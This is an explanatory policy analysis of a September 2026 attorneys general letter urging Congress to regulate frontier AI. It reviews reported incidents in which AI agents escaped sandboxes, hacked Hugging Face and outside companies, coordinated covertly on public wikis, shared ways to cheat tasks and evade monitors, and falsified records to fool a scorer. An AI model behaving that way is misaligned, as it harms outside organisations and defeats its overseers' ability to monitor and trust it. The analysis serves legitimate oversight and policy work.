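# The September 2026 letter from 26 attorneys general asking Congress to regulate AI and leave state AI laws in place

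## The letter, its signers and what it asks Congress to do

On September 24, 2026, the attorneys general of 24 US states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa released a joint letter to the leaders of Congress. They asked Congress to regulate the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) immediately, leave state AI laws in place, and let state officials enforce the new federal rules. Congress had not yet passed a general law on AI safety. California, New York and Illinois had passed their own laws, and the Trump administration had so far rejected calls for federal regulation, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026).

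The immediate cause of the letter was a series of incidents involving AI agents, which are AI models that take actions by themselves, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. In July, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository where developers share AI models. Other companies then disclosed similar incidents.

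The letter is dated September 23 and was released the next day. Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, led the coalition. The letter went to House Speaker Mike Johnson, House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer. The attorneys general of Connecticut, Illinois, Minnesota and Oregon each posted a copy with their press releases. Those copies are a better basis than the press releases for drafting a bill that meets the letter's demands, because at least one office left a demand out of its summary and several attorneys general added points of their own.

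### The signers

Eight of the 24 states are in the West: Arizona, California, Colorado, Hawaii, Nevada, New Mexico, Oregon and Washington. Seven are in the Northeast: Connecticut, Maine, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York, Rhode Island and Vermont. Five are in the South as the Census Bureau defines it: Delaware, Maryland, North Carolina, Oklahoma and Virginia. Four are in the Midwest: Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin.

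Some coverage gives a different number. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026) gives 23 in its headline and text, but it lists 23 states "in addition to New York", which makes 24. The count of 23 presumably leaves out New York. The list in KIRO 7's *Wash. AG Nick Brown calls for checks on AI development from Congress* (2026) also comes to 24, counting Washington, the station's home state.

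The coalition is bipartisan, as the attorneys general say, but Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma is the only Republican among the state signers. The other state signers are Democrats or were appointed by the Democratic governors they serve under. American Samoa's attorney general, Gwen Tauiliili-Langkilde, is harder to classify. She holds her post by appointment and took office in February 2025 under Governor Nikolao Pula, a Republican. The letter is therefore weak evidence of Republican support for a bill.

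Some Republican attorneys general who did not sign the letter have also challenged AI companies. In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general led by Brenna Bird of Iowa demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests. Dave Sunday's office announced in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that he had joined a 15-state coalition pressing the company over the same breach. Only Oklahoma signed both Bird's letter and James's, as Connecticut Daily Intel noted. Bird's letter went to the company, while James's went to Congress and attached conditions about state power. Either difference might explain why so few Republicans signed James's letter.

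### What a joint letter can do

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a state or territory, who enforces its consumer protection and other laws in court. Most of the laws these officials use against technology companies are general bans on unfair and deceptive business practices, not laws about AI. In *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (2025), the law firm Kelley Drye predicted that attorneys general would keep using those bans against AI companies whatever Congress decided. The firm also noted that attorneys general had resisted federal privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 because the bills would have overridden state law.

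The September letter is a request, not a lawsuit or a formal legal opinion, and its four addressees are free to ignore it. Attorneys general have no vote in Congress, so a letter with many signatures is one of the few ways they can show congressional leaders how many states care about a question. They can organise one through established bodies such as the National Association of Attorneys General, which describes itself in *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* as a nonpartisan forum that fosters bipartisan collaboration among its members.

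In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, after attorneys general of both parties had campaigned against it. Many others also opposed it, so the vote is weak evidence of what the attorneys general's letters achieve by themselves. It does show that their position can win almost the whole Senate when the only question is whether to block state laws. The September 2026 letter is more ambitious because it also asks Congress to regulate AI.

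A joint letter may not include everything each signer thinks. When attorneys general opposed the 2025 moratorium, Phil Weiser of Colorado also sent Congress his own letter, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE: AI Moratorium Comment*, to stress some of their points and add views drawn from his experience in Colorado. Colorado is among the 2026 signers. The signers also have a stake in what Congress decides. Their offices would lose power if federal law displaced state AI laws, and would gain it if Congress let them enforce federal rules. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it is a reason for caution on these points.

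### The demands

The demands concern what the attorneys general call "frontier AI labs". The more common legal term is frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies count, but legislators agree more closely on what those companies should do. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compared state bills with rules abroad in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found four recurring measures. One was a safety framework, a developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them.

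The attorneys general made seven requests. In the letter's order, they want:

1. Federal oversight of safety testing and safety standards, with experts in AI model safety in charge and consistent performance benchmarks behind it.
2. A uniform and transparent response to AI incidents, with government in the lead and public findings, so that the industry can adapt quickly.
3. Safety infrastructure, and experienced leaders who can make critical safety decisions "unburdened by profit maximization".
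4. International cooperation to pace the advance of AI and to prevent harmful superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks.
5. Safeguards against anticompetitive behaviour.
6. No preemption of state laws. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law.
7. Full authority for state officials to enforce the federal protections.

Most of this wording follows the five-point summary in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). Kwame Raoul's office merged the last two requests and left out the safeguards against anticompetitive behaviour, which Connecticut Daily Intel reported directly after international cooperation. That placement makes sense because rival companies that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, and a government that wants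 them to coordinate on safety has to stop them from coordinating on prices or shutting out competitors.

News coverage omitted more of the letter's requests. ABC News listed testing oversight, international cooperation and independent safety leaders, and mentioned the argument over state authority only as background. KIRO 7 listed testing, incident response and agreements to enforce standards. Neither outlet reported that the attorneys general had asked Congress not to preempt state law, or that they wanted to enforce the federal rules themselves.

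According to Raoul's office, any regulatory scheme that Congress considers "must include" all of these elements. A bill would not meet the request if it set demanding federal tests but overrode state AI laws, or if it protected state laws but created no federal oversight. A bill that created federal oversight and protected state laws would still fall short if it left all enforcement to a federal agency.

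The requests are much more specific about aims than about how to achieve them. Raoul's office named no agency to run the testing, no size at which a developer would come under the rules, no penalty and no deadline. Congress would have to decide all of these, and two bills could differ on every one yet both plausibly meet the requests. Congress would have less discretion over the requests about state law, because a federal law either leaves a given state AI law in force or overrides it, although the wording of the clause protecting state laws can still determine which ones remain.

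The letter's list of requests mentions pace only in the fourth, on international cooperation. Press releases from the offices of Raoul, Keith Ellison of Minnesota and Dana Nessel of Michigan all use the same sentence, which says the coalition wants AI development to proceed "at an intentional pace". That sounds like a call to limit the speed of development in the United States. As the list is worded, a bill could meet the fourth request by directing the government to seek agreements with other countries, without capping what an American company may train in the meantime. It is unclear whether such a bill would satisfy the signers.

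### Two arguments, one for federal rules and one for state power

The attorneys general began their case for federal oversight by warning that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security". They traced the behaviour of the escaped agents to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for outcomes scored as successful. In their account, a model rewarded for reaching a goal, regardless of how, will take reckless measures to reach it.

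The attorneys general conceded that the labs may be able to prevent these harms on their own, but wrote that "their incentives make it unlikely that they will act with sufficient speed or effectiveness". This claim makes the problem a legal one rather than an engineering one. Congress could pay for research if the labs lacked only the knowledge to contain their agents, but if they have the means and lack the motive, as the signers believe, someone outside the companies has to give them a reason to act.

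The attorneys general also cited people who work at AI companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that confidence in safety has to constrain the scaling of AI systems. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had written that international coordination would need government support. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade.

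Protecting state law requires a different argument, and those three statements offer little support for it because none is about the states. In the release that The Alpena News published as *Attorney General Nessel calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026), Nessel's office also cited OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who had called for mandatory, "national" safety regulation. A company can want national regulation because it would replace fifty sets of state rules with one. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that technology companies were already pressing for national standards in late 2025 while trying to avoid state laws due to take effect in 2026.

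In the passages of the letter that news outlets quoted, the attorneys general cite national security as a reason for Congress to act. They don't cite it, either there or in their press releases, as a reason to leave state laws alone. National security is more often used to argue for federal preemption of state laws. Someone who thinks that advanced AI threatens the whole country can easily conclude that one federal authority should govern it, and can fully accept the attorneys general's account of the danger while rejecting their position on preemption.

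The signers' reasons for state power are more practical. States have a duty to protect their residents, several have already passed laws, and the attorneys general told Congress that they were working to hold the labs accountable under existing state law. In the same sentence, they wrote that federal oversight was "urgently needed to prevent future disasters". Their position is coherent, since they want federal rules because the states cannot manage the danger alone, and want to keep state laws in case Washington does too little. But the argument for keeping state laws rests on distrust of Congress and federal regulators, which evidence about runaway agents does not justify. A sponsor who wants to defend the state-law clauses of a bill will need other evidence, chiefly about how state laws have worked.

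### Statements by individual attorneys general

The signers' statements differ considerably in emphasis. James kept to the incidents, saying that reports of agents "breaking containment" had shocked the nation and that Congress should act swiftly to prevent more. Raoul spoke of adapting cautiously to AI and tied regulation to infrastructure and national security. Nick Brown of Washington went further than either, warning of "potentially existential risks" if lawmakers did nothing. On the day of the release, Kris Mayes of Arizona announced that she had joined. Her office used the coalition's phrase about unchecked AI in the announcement's title, *Attorney General Mayes Urges Congress to Protect Americans from Unchecked AI Development*.

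Other attorneys general emphasized the states' role. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General, 2026) gives a subheading to preemption and state enforcement. Ellison also compared AI with aircraft and aspirin, which the government regulates to protect the public. Dan Rayfield of Oregon wanted real federal safety standards "without tying the hands of states that are ready to act" (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence*). Nessel asked for meaningful federal oversight that would still let states protect their residents.

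William Tong of Connecticut was the most partisan, calling President Trump "worse than useless" and accusing him of callous inaction. He also wanted federal rules to protect jobs, but job protection is not among the coalition's seven requests. Drummond, the Republican, signed the joint letter but not Tong's remarks, so a bill's sponsor seeking more Republican support would do well to quote only the letter.

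The accusations against OpenAI also vary in strength between the press releases. Raoul's office said the agents' actions would "likely" have been criminal if a human had performed them, while Nessel's and Rayfield's offices omitted "likely". Both of those offices also accused OpenAI of knowing what its agents could do and failing to monitor them. Raoul's office left that accusation out of its account of the attack, although Connecticut Daily Intel reported that it was in the letter.

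## Checking the incidents the letter relies on

Most of what the attorneys general told Congress about these incidents is accurate, and OpenAI's own reports confirm some of the most damaging parts. The claims about the number of agents working together in May and about the incident at a Chinese lab need care before a sponsor copies them into a bill's findings, the opening clauses in which Congress states the facts that justify a law. The letter's conclusions about the cause, what OpenAI knew and future danger are harder to establish than the incidents themselves.

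### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began during a routine test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The test used a set of tasks called ExploitGym, which an agent passes by breaking into a target and retrieving a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and left out the safeguards in its public products so that it could see the models' full ability. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

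The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| May 26 | Agents get around a block on internet access. An OpenAI team notices similar activity at about this time. |
| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator control of an internal software service. An alert leads staff to the test, but they advise that it need not stop. |
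| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes the service. Staff discover the compromise and take the service offline. |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| July 8–9 | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
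| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role. |

Hugging Face made the breach public on July 16, a date that Connecticut Daily Intel's account of the letter mistakenly gave for the breach itself. The attorneys general were right that OpenAI acknowledged its role within a week of the disclosure.

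Hugging Face found the intrusion first. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its July 21 post that Hugging Face staff had already begun to contain the damage when OpenAI contacted them. It also wrote there that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true only in a limited sense. The July 19 alert concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI's network several days after the break-in. OpenAI staff connected that activity to the break-in the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

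The harm was serious. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for the company's cloud accounts and messaging platform, and copied some private data into public datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. The letter's phrase "stolen credentials" is fair, because the agents started with 14 user credentials that someone had left exposed in a public dataset, then took others from inside Hugging Face's systems.

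Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, which a writer for Fortune (2026) called an account of "the first significant autonomous AI hack". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, initially praised OpenAI's cooperation. On July 25 he asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including releasing details for others to study, and for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. The same day, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

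### The 1,200 agents

The figure of 1,200 comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI invited two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to study the attack. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board between July 8 and July 13, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

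Connecticut Daily Intel reported the attorneys general as saying that more than 1,200 agents had collaborated "as early as May", but the count of 1,200 is for six days in July. Agents were already communicating in May. OpenAI's own report describes agents in training that month leaving notes for one another in a shared software service until the notes became a message board. METR did not investigate May, which fell outside the dates OpenAI had set. The error in the date may come from the news summary, so a drafter should check the sentence against the signed letter before using it.

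The attorneys general used the number to accuse OpenAI of playing down the attack. In Connecticut Daily Intel's paraphrase, they wrote that the company had first described "a few agents" going to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. OpenAI's July 21 post referred to "the models" and gave no number. It also called the incident "unprecedented" and its own findings preliminary, which weighs against the accusation. But the post left out the message board, the hundreds of agents and the warnings since May. The accusation fairly describes what the public learned in July, though it doesn't show that the people who wrote the post knew more than they published.

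METR also gave a different reason for the attack than OpenAI, which had written in July that the agents wanted test solutions. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but thought an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained them legitimately. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

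OpenAI had considerable control over this investigation. The researchers had six days on its premises, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. METR said that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, as saying that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". METR wrote that it had considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. Any resulting bias would probably have made the findings milder, so the arrangement is a poor reason to think that METR exaggerated.

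### The German wiki

The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after news reports. This is correct about disclosure to the public. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, published by Reuters on September 4, Seetharaman and Satter reported that agents had been using DseWiki, a site for programmers, as a message board since May. Two people familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the story appeared.

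The site's human moderator noticed the activity on June 2 but took it for spam, according to Business Today (2026). In late August, outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, identified it as the work of AI agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits, in which agents traded ways to cheat on tasks and hide from monitors. When the moderator began deleting pages, the agents made backups. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents used 3,700 different names, though one agent may have used several.

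OpenAI replied that the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so did not belong in a report on it. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. According to Nolan, the company also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI. It would not say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have told a regulator before it told the public.

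The wiki also matters to the attorneys general's case because it may not be open to an excuse available for the July test. OpenAI had told the agents in that test to hack something, so a sceptic could say that they merely hacked too much. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Seetharaman and Satter that the findings suggested rogue behaviour may not be confined to cybersecurity tests. He also called the agents' attempts to tamper with the site hacking, which OpenAI disputed. Volunteers have since found more sites where they believe agents gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). For a drafter, those sites are only leads until a company confirms them.

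### Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese lab

Anthropic did report similar incidents, but its models already had internet access and did not have to break out of anything. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of three outside organisations. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by one contractor. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model connected.

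Anthropic described the damage in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026):

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
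- An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic had called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. It withdrew that view in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the target was real. The model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When they recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still a high rate for this kind of behaviour.

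Anthropic also gave reasons to see its incidents as narrower than OpenAI's. Each run involved a single agent that kept to its assigned exercise, and the company found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. METR has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further incident, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

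The Meta claim is broadly sound. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in August 2026 in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The claim about a Chinese lab is much weaker, because Connecticut Daily Intel did not name the lab and the Illinois Attorney General's press release mentions only Anthropic and Meta. A sponsor should leave the lab out of a bill's findings until someone identifies it. The broader point that other companies have had such problems does not depend on this claim, since The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

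### Whether reinforcement learning was the cause

The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning for the agents' behaviour. Raoul's office called the behaviour "a direct result" of training and said the industry had known about it for years. The industry did know about the general problem, which researchers call reward hacking, where a model collects its reward by completing a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, includes a well-known example from a decade ago, in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

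There is also evidence that training contributed to the July attack. During one training run for the research model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which the company thinks "may have contributed" to what happened later. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common, and OpenAI believes this came from training in which agents were supposed to work together. These admissions go against the company's interest, so they deserve some weight, but they do not show how much training contributed to the attack.

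The test conditions also mattered. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the attack, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. How a company runs a trained model can therefore greatly change how dangerous it is.

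Anthropic's evidence is more mixed. The company found no single root cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It appeared in reinforcement learning runs but did not increase as training went on, and adding more exercises in good conduct to that training reduced it. A federal rule against reinforcement learning itself would therefore also restrict one way companies correct this behaviour. A rule about what developers reward and how they check for cheating would fit the evidence better.

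OpenAI now plans to reward models for how they complete tasks and for stopping when a task is impossible. This is a sensible change, but it may not be enough, since a capable agent could try to deceive a stricter scorer too. The agents in July already believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained the flag, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to get past that check, which OpenAI had never implemented.

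### What OpenAI knew

The attorneys general accused OpenAI of knowing what its agents could do and failing to monitor them adequately. The second charge is well supported. OpenAI had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

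What OpenAI knew is harder to establish because different people there knew different things. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Responders traced an alert to the ExploitGym test on June 27, and by July 5 staff knew that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI maintains that the leaders handling that incident did not understand the significance of the message board. Its staff closed the known weaknesses and restarted the tests two days later.

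OpenAI's two August accounts differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. In the technical report, it wrote that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post that they "should have". According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had also said on July 20, a day before admitting its role in the attack, that it had paused another unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The fairest reading is that OpenAI had ample warning that its agents could escape, but the warning did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. Nothing in these accounts shows that anyone at OpenAI expected an attack on another company.

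### Whether a person would have committed a crime

Several attorneys general added that the agents' conduct would have been criminal if a human had done it. This is very likely right for the Hugging Face attack. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A person who used other people's credentials to enter a company's servers and copy its private code would be doing that. A person in the agents' position would also struggle to plead ignorance, since one agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and others refused to take part because they considered it unethical.

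The comparison is less certain for Anthropic's incidents. A person hired for a security exercise, and told that everything within reach was simulated, could argue that they did not intend to enter a real company's computers. That defence would depend heavily on what a jury believed about the person's state of mind, and it would be weakest in the Mythos 5 case, where there were strong signs that the target was real. The version from Raoul's office includes the word "likely", so it is safer to quote than those that omit it.

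These facts don't establish that OpenAI committed a crime. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the law on AI-enabled hacking is still unclear, because the offence is *knowingly* hacking a website and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. This uncertainty is a stronger argument for new legislation than the comparison with a human criminal, because criminal law may hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would send a person to prison but no person had the necessary intent.

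### The insiders

The three industry figures quoted in the letter were making narrower points than the letter does. Jakub Pachocki's principle, that confidence in safety should constrain the scaling of AI, is one OpenAI says it already follows. The company paused some reinforcement learning after the attack, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Days later it began releasing Astra, a model whose written reasoning reveals less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. The attorneys general could fairly ask who decides when confidence is high enough, but in the sentence they quoted, Pachocki does not call for a regulator to decide.

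Dario Amodei's remark that coordination "will require government support" concerns agreements between countries. It fits his company Anthropic's call for a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing AI development. The remark is good support for the attorneys general's request for international cooperation, but little support for federal testing rules.

Evan Hubinger's extinction estimate needs the most care. It is a personal judgment, not a finding by Anthropic, and he considered current models low-risk, as the Center for AI Safety reported in its September 2026 newsletter, *AISN #81*. He is worried about superintelligence, for which he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan". A sponsor who cites his estimate alongside the Hugging Face attack would suggest that he based the estimate on the attack.

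### What the failed tests show about wider danger

The incidents show that companies have tested models capable of serious attacks without reliably keeping them away from real targets. OpenAI's agents broke through its barriers, while Anthropic's contractor had left a connection open. Outsiders were the first to notice the Hugging Face intrusion and the strange posts on the wiki, and Anthropic took months to discover its January incident. These facts support federal rules on how companies contain and monitor models before release, when the safeguards used in public products may be switched off.

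The incidents provide much less evidence for the attorneys general's warning that AI "could soon threaten" the financial system and critical infrastructure. The companies described targets including a repository for AI models, a cloud customer's application and a security vendor's database, but not banks or power grids. Mythos 5 probably came closest to finance when it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It failed and signed up with a free email service instead.

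The warning could still be right. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team, and agents took over much of its infrastructure in a weekend. Some banks and utilities may be easier to break into, but others keep their most important systems off the internet, and these incidents don't show which matters more. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to have similar abilities soon, and warns that people may use them for deliberate attacks. It has a commercial interest in that forecast because it promotes its own models as tools for cyber defence. Congress would need direct evidence from banks, utilities and the agencies that oversee them to treat the danger to those systems as established. A bill's findings can describe the failed tests as fact, but should keep the attorneys general's "could" when describing the risk to infrastructure.

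## Setting up federal oversight of safety testing

The attorneys general first demand federal oversight of safety testing and safety standards. The Illinois Attorney General adds that this oversight must be led by experts in AI model safety and backed by "consistent performance benchmarks". A benchmark is a set of tasks used to score models and compare them.

The letter's wording leaves room for very different laws. "Oversight" could mean that a federal agency tests every model, or only that it checks the developers' own tests. Experts could run the agency or advise the political appointees who do. "Consistent" could mean the same tests for every company or the same tests every year, which is much harder to achieve. "Performance" could mean what a model can do or what it will do, and a test of the first doesn't measure the second. But the attorneys general were describing what a regulatory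 scheme must contain, so a bill that only funded voluntary testing would probably fall short of their request.

### The federal testing centre

The government already has a small body that tests frontier models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Because the name may change again, a bill should identify it by its parent institute and its functions.

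The centre gets access to models through agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024, and a spokesperson described them as ongoing in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers could see what the models could do. NIST expected the work to lead to "voluntary product improvements" and did not announce any power to demand access to a model or stop a release.

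The centre is also short of money and leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. One director lasted only days in April and the next resigned after a few months, so the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

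The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber directors. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others hope that the move will bring the centre influence and funds. To put experts in charge, a bill would therefore have to set qualifications for the director, require the centre to publish its findings and provide a budget, as well as give the centre new duties.

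In June, President Trump gave a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), the lead on one kind of testing. His Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance.

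The White House finished the voluntary framework on August 3 but did not disclose its text, metrics or start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It was still secret on September 10, two weeks before the attorneys general released their letter, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret is defensible because a developer could train a model on them, but keeping the framework's rules secret is harder to justify.

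### Which developers and models to cover

A law can identify frontier developers by the computing power they use in training, by their revenue or by what their models can do. A developer knows its computing power and revenue before any testing, but neither directly measures danger. What a model can do is a better measure, but nobody knows it until the model is tested. Under the executive order, developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered, which works for companies willing to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow.

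A mandatory scheme could use both kinds of trigger. Developers above a set level of computing power or spending would go through a first round of tests, and their models might then need fuller tests, depending on the results. Revenue is a poor trigger by itself, because a new company can raise enough money to train a dangerous model before it sells anything.

The executive order's focus on hacking is also too narrow for what the attorneys general want. It could leave out a model that is only modestly good at hacking but gives useful help with biological weapons or tries to evade its developer's controls. A definition limited to commercial products would be even worse, because it would leave out unreleased research models like the one that did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face.

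### Who should run the tests

A federal agency has legal authority, can use classified information and does not depend on developers for business, but it can still be a poor judge of its own work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and long-term government sponsors. Those sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on AI developers for money. The paper acknowledges that an extra assessor would add time and cost. The proposal also deals mainly with hacking, and a sponsor would need to find out whether the centres are as strong in other areas of model safety.

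Much of the specialist experience is in private organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Independence can be compromised in other ways too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR, the nonprofit that investigated the July attack, would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

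Congress can address this with rules on conflicts of interest, and by having the agency choose the evaluator and pay it with fees from all covered developers. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, so private evaluators will need to expand in any case.

Developers will keep testing their own models whatever Congress decides, because they have the equipment and see the models first. But the attorneys general argued that the labs' incentives make them slow to act, so they could hardly accept those tests as sufficient. The most workable arrangement is probably for the agency to set the standards and keep the power to test, while approved evaluators, whom the developer should not choose, do most of the testing.

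### When to test

A safety test just before release would have come too late for the July attack. Apollo Research makes this argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) and recommends placing outside staff inside AI companies during development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and has since taken on embedded evaluation work at OpenAI, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But OpenAI's own timeline supports the argument, because agents were leaving each other notes during training in May.

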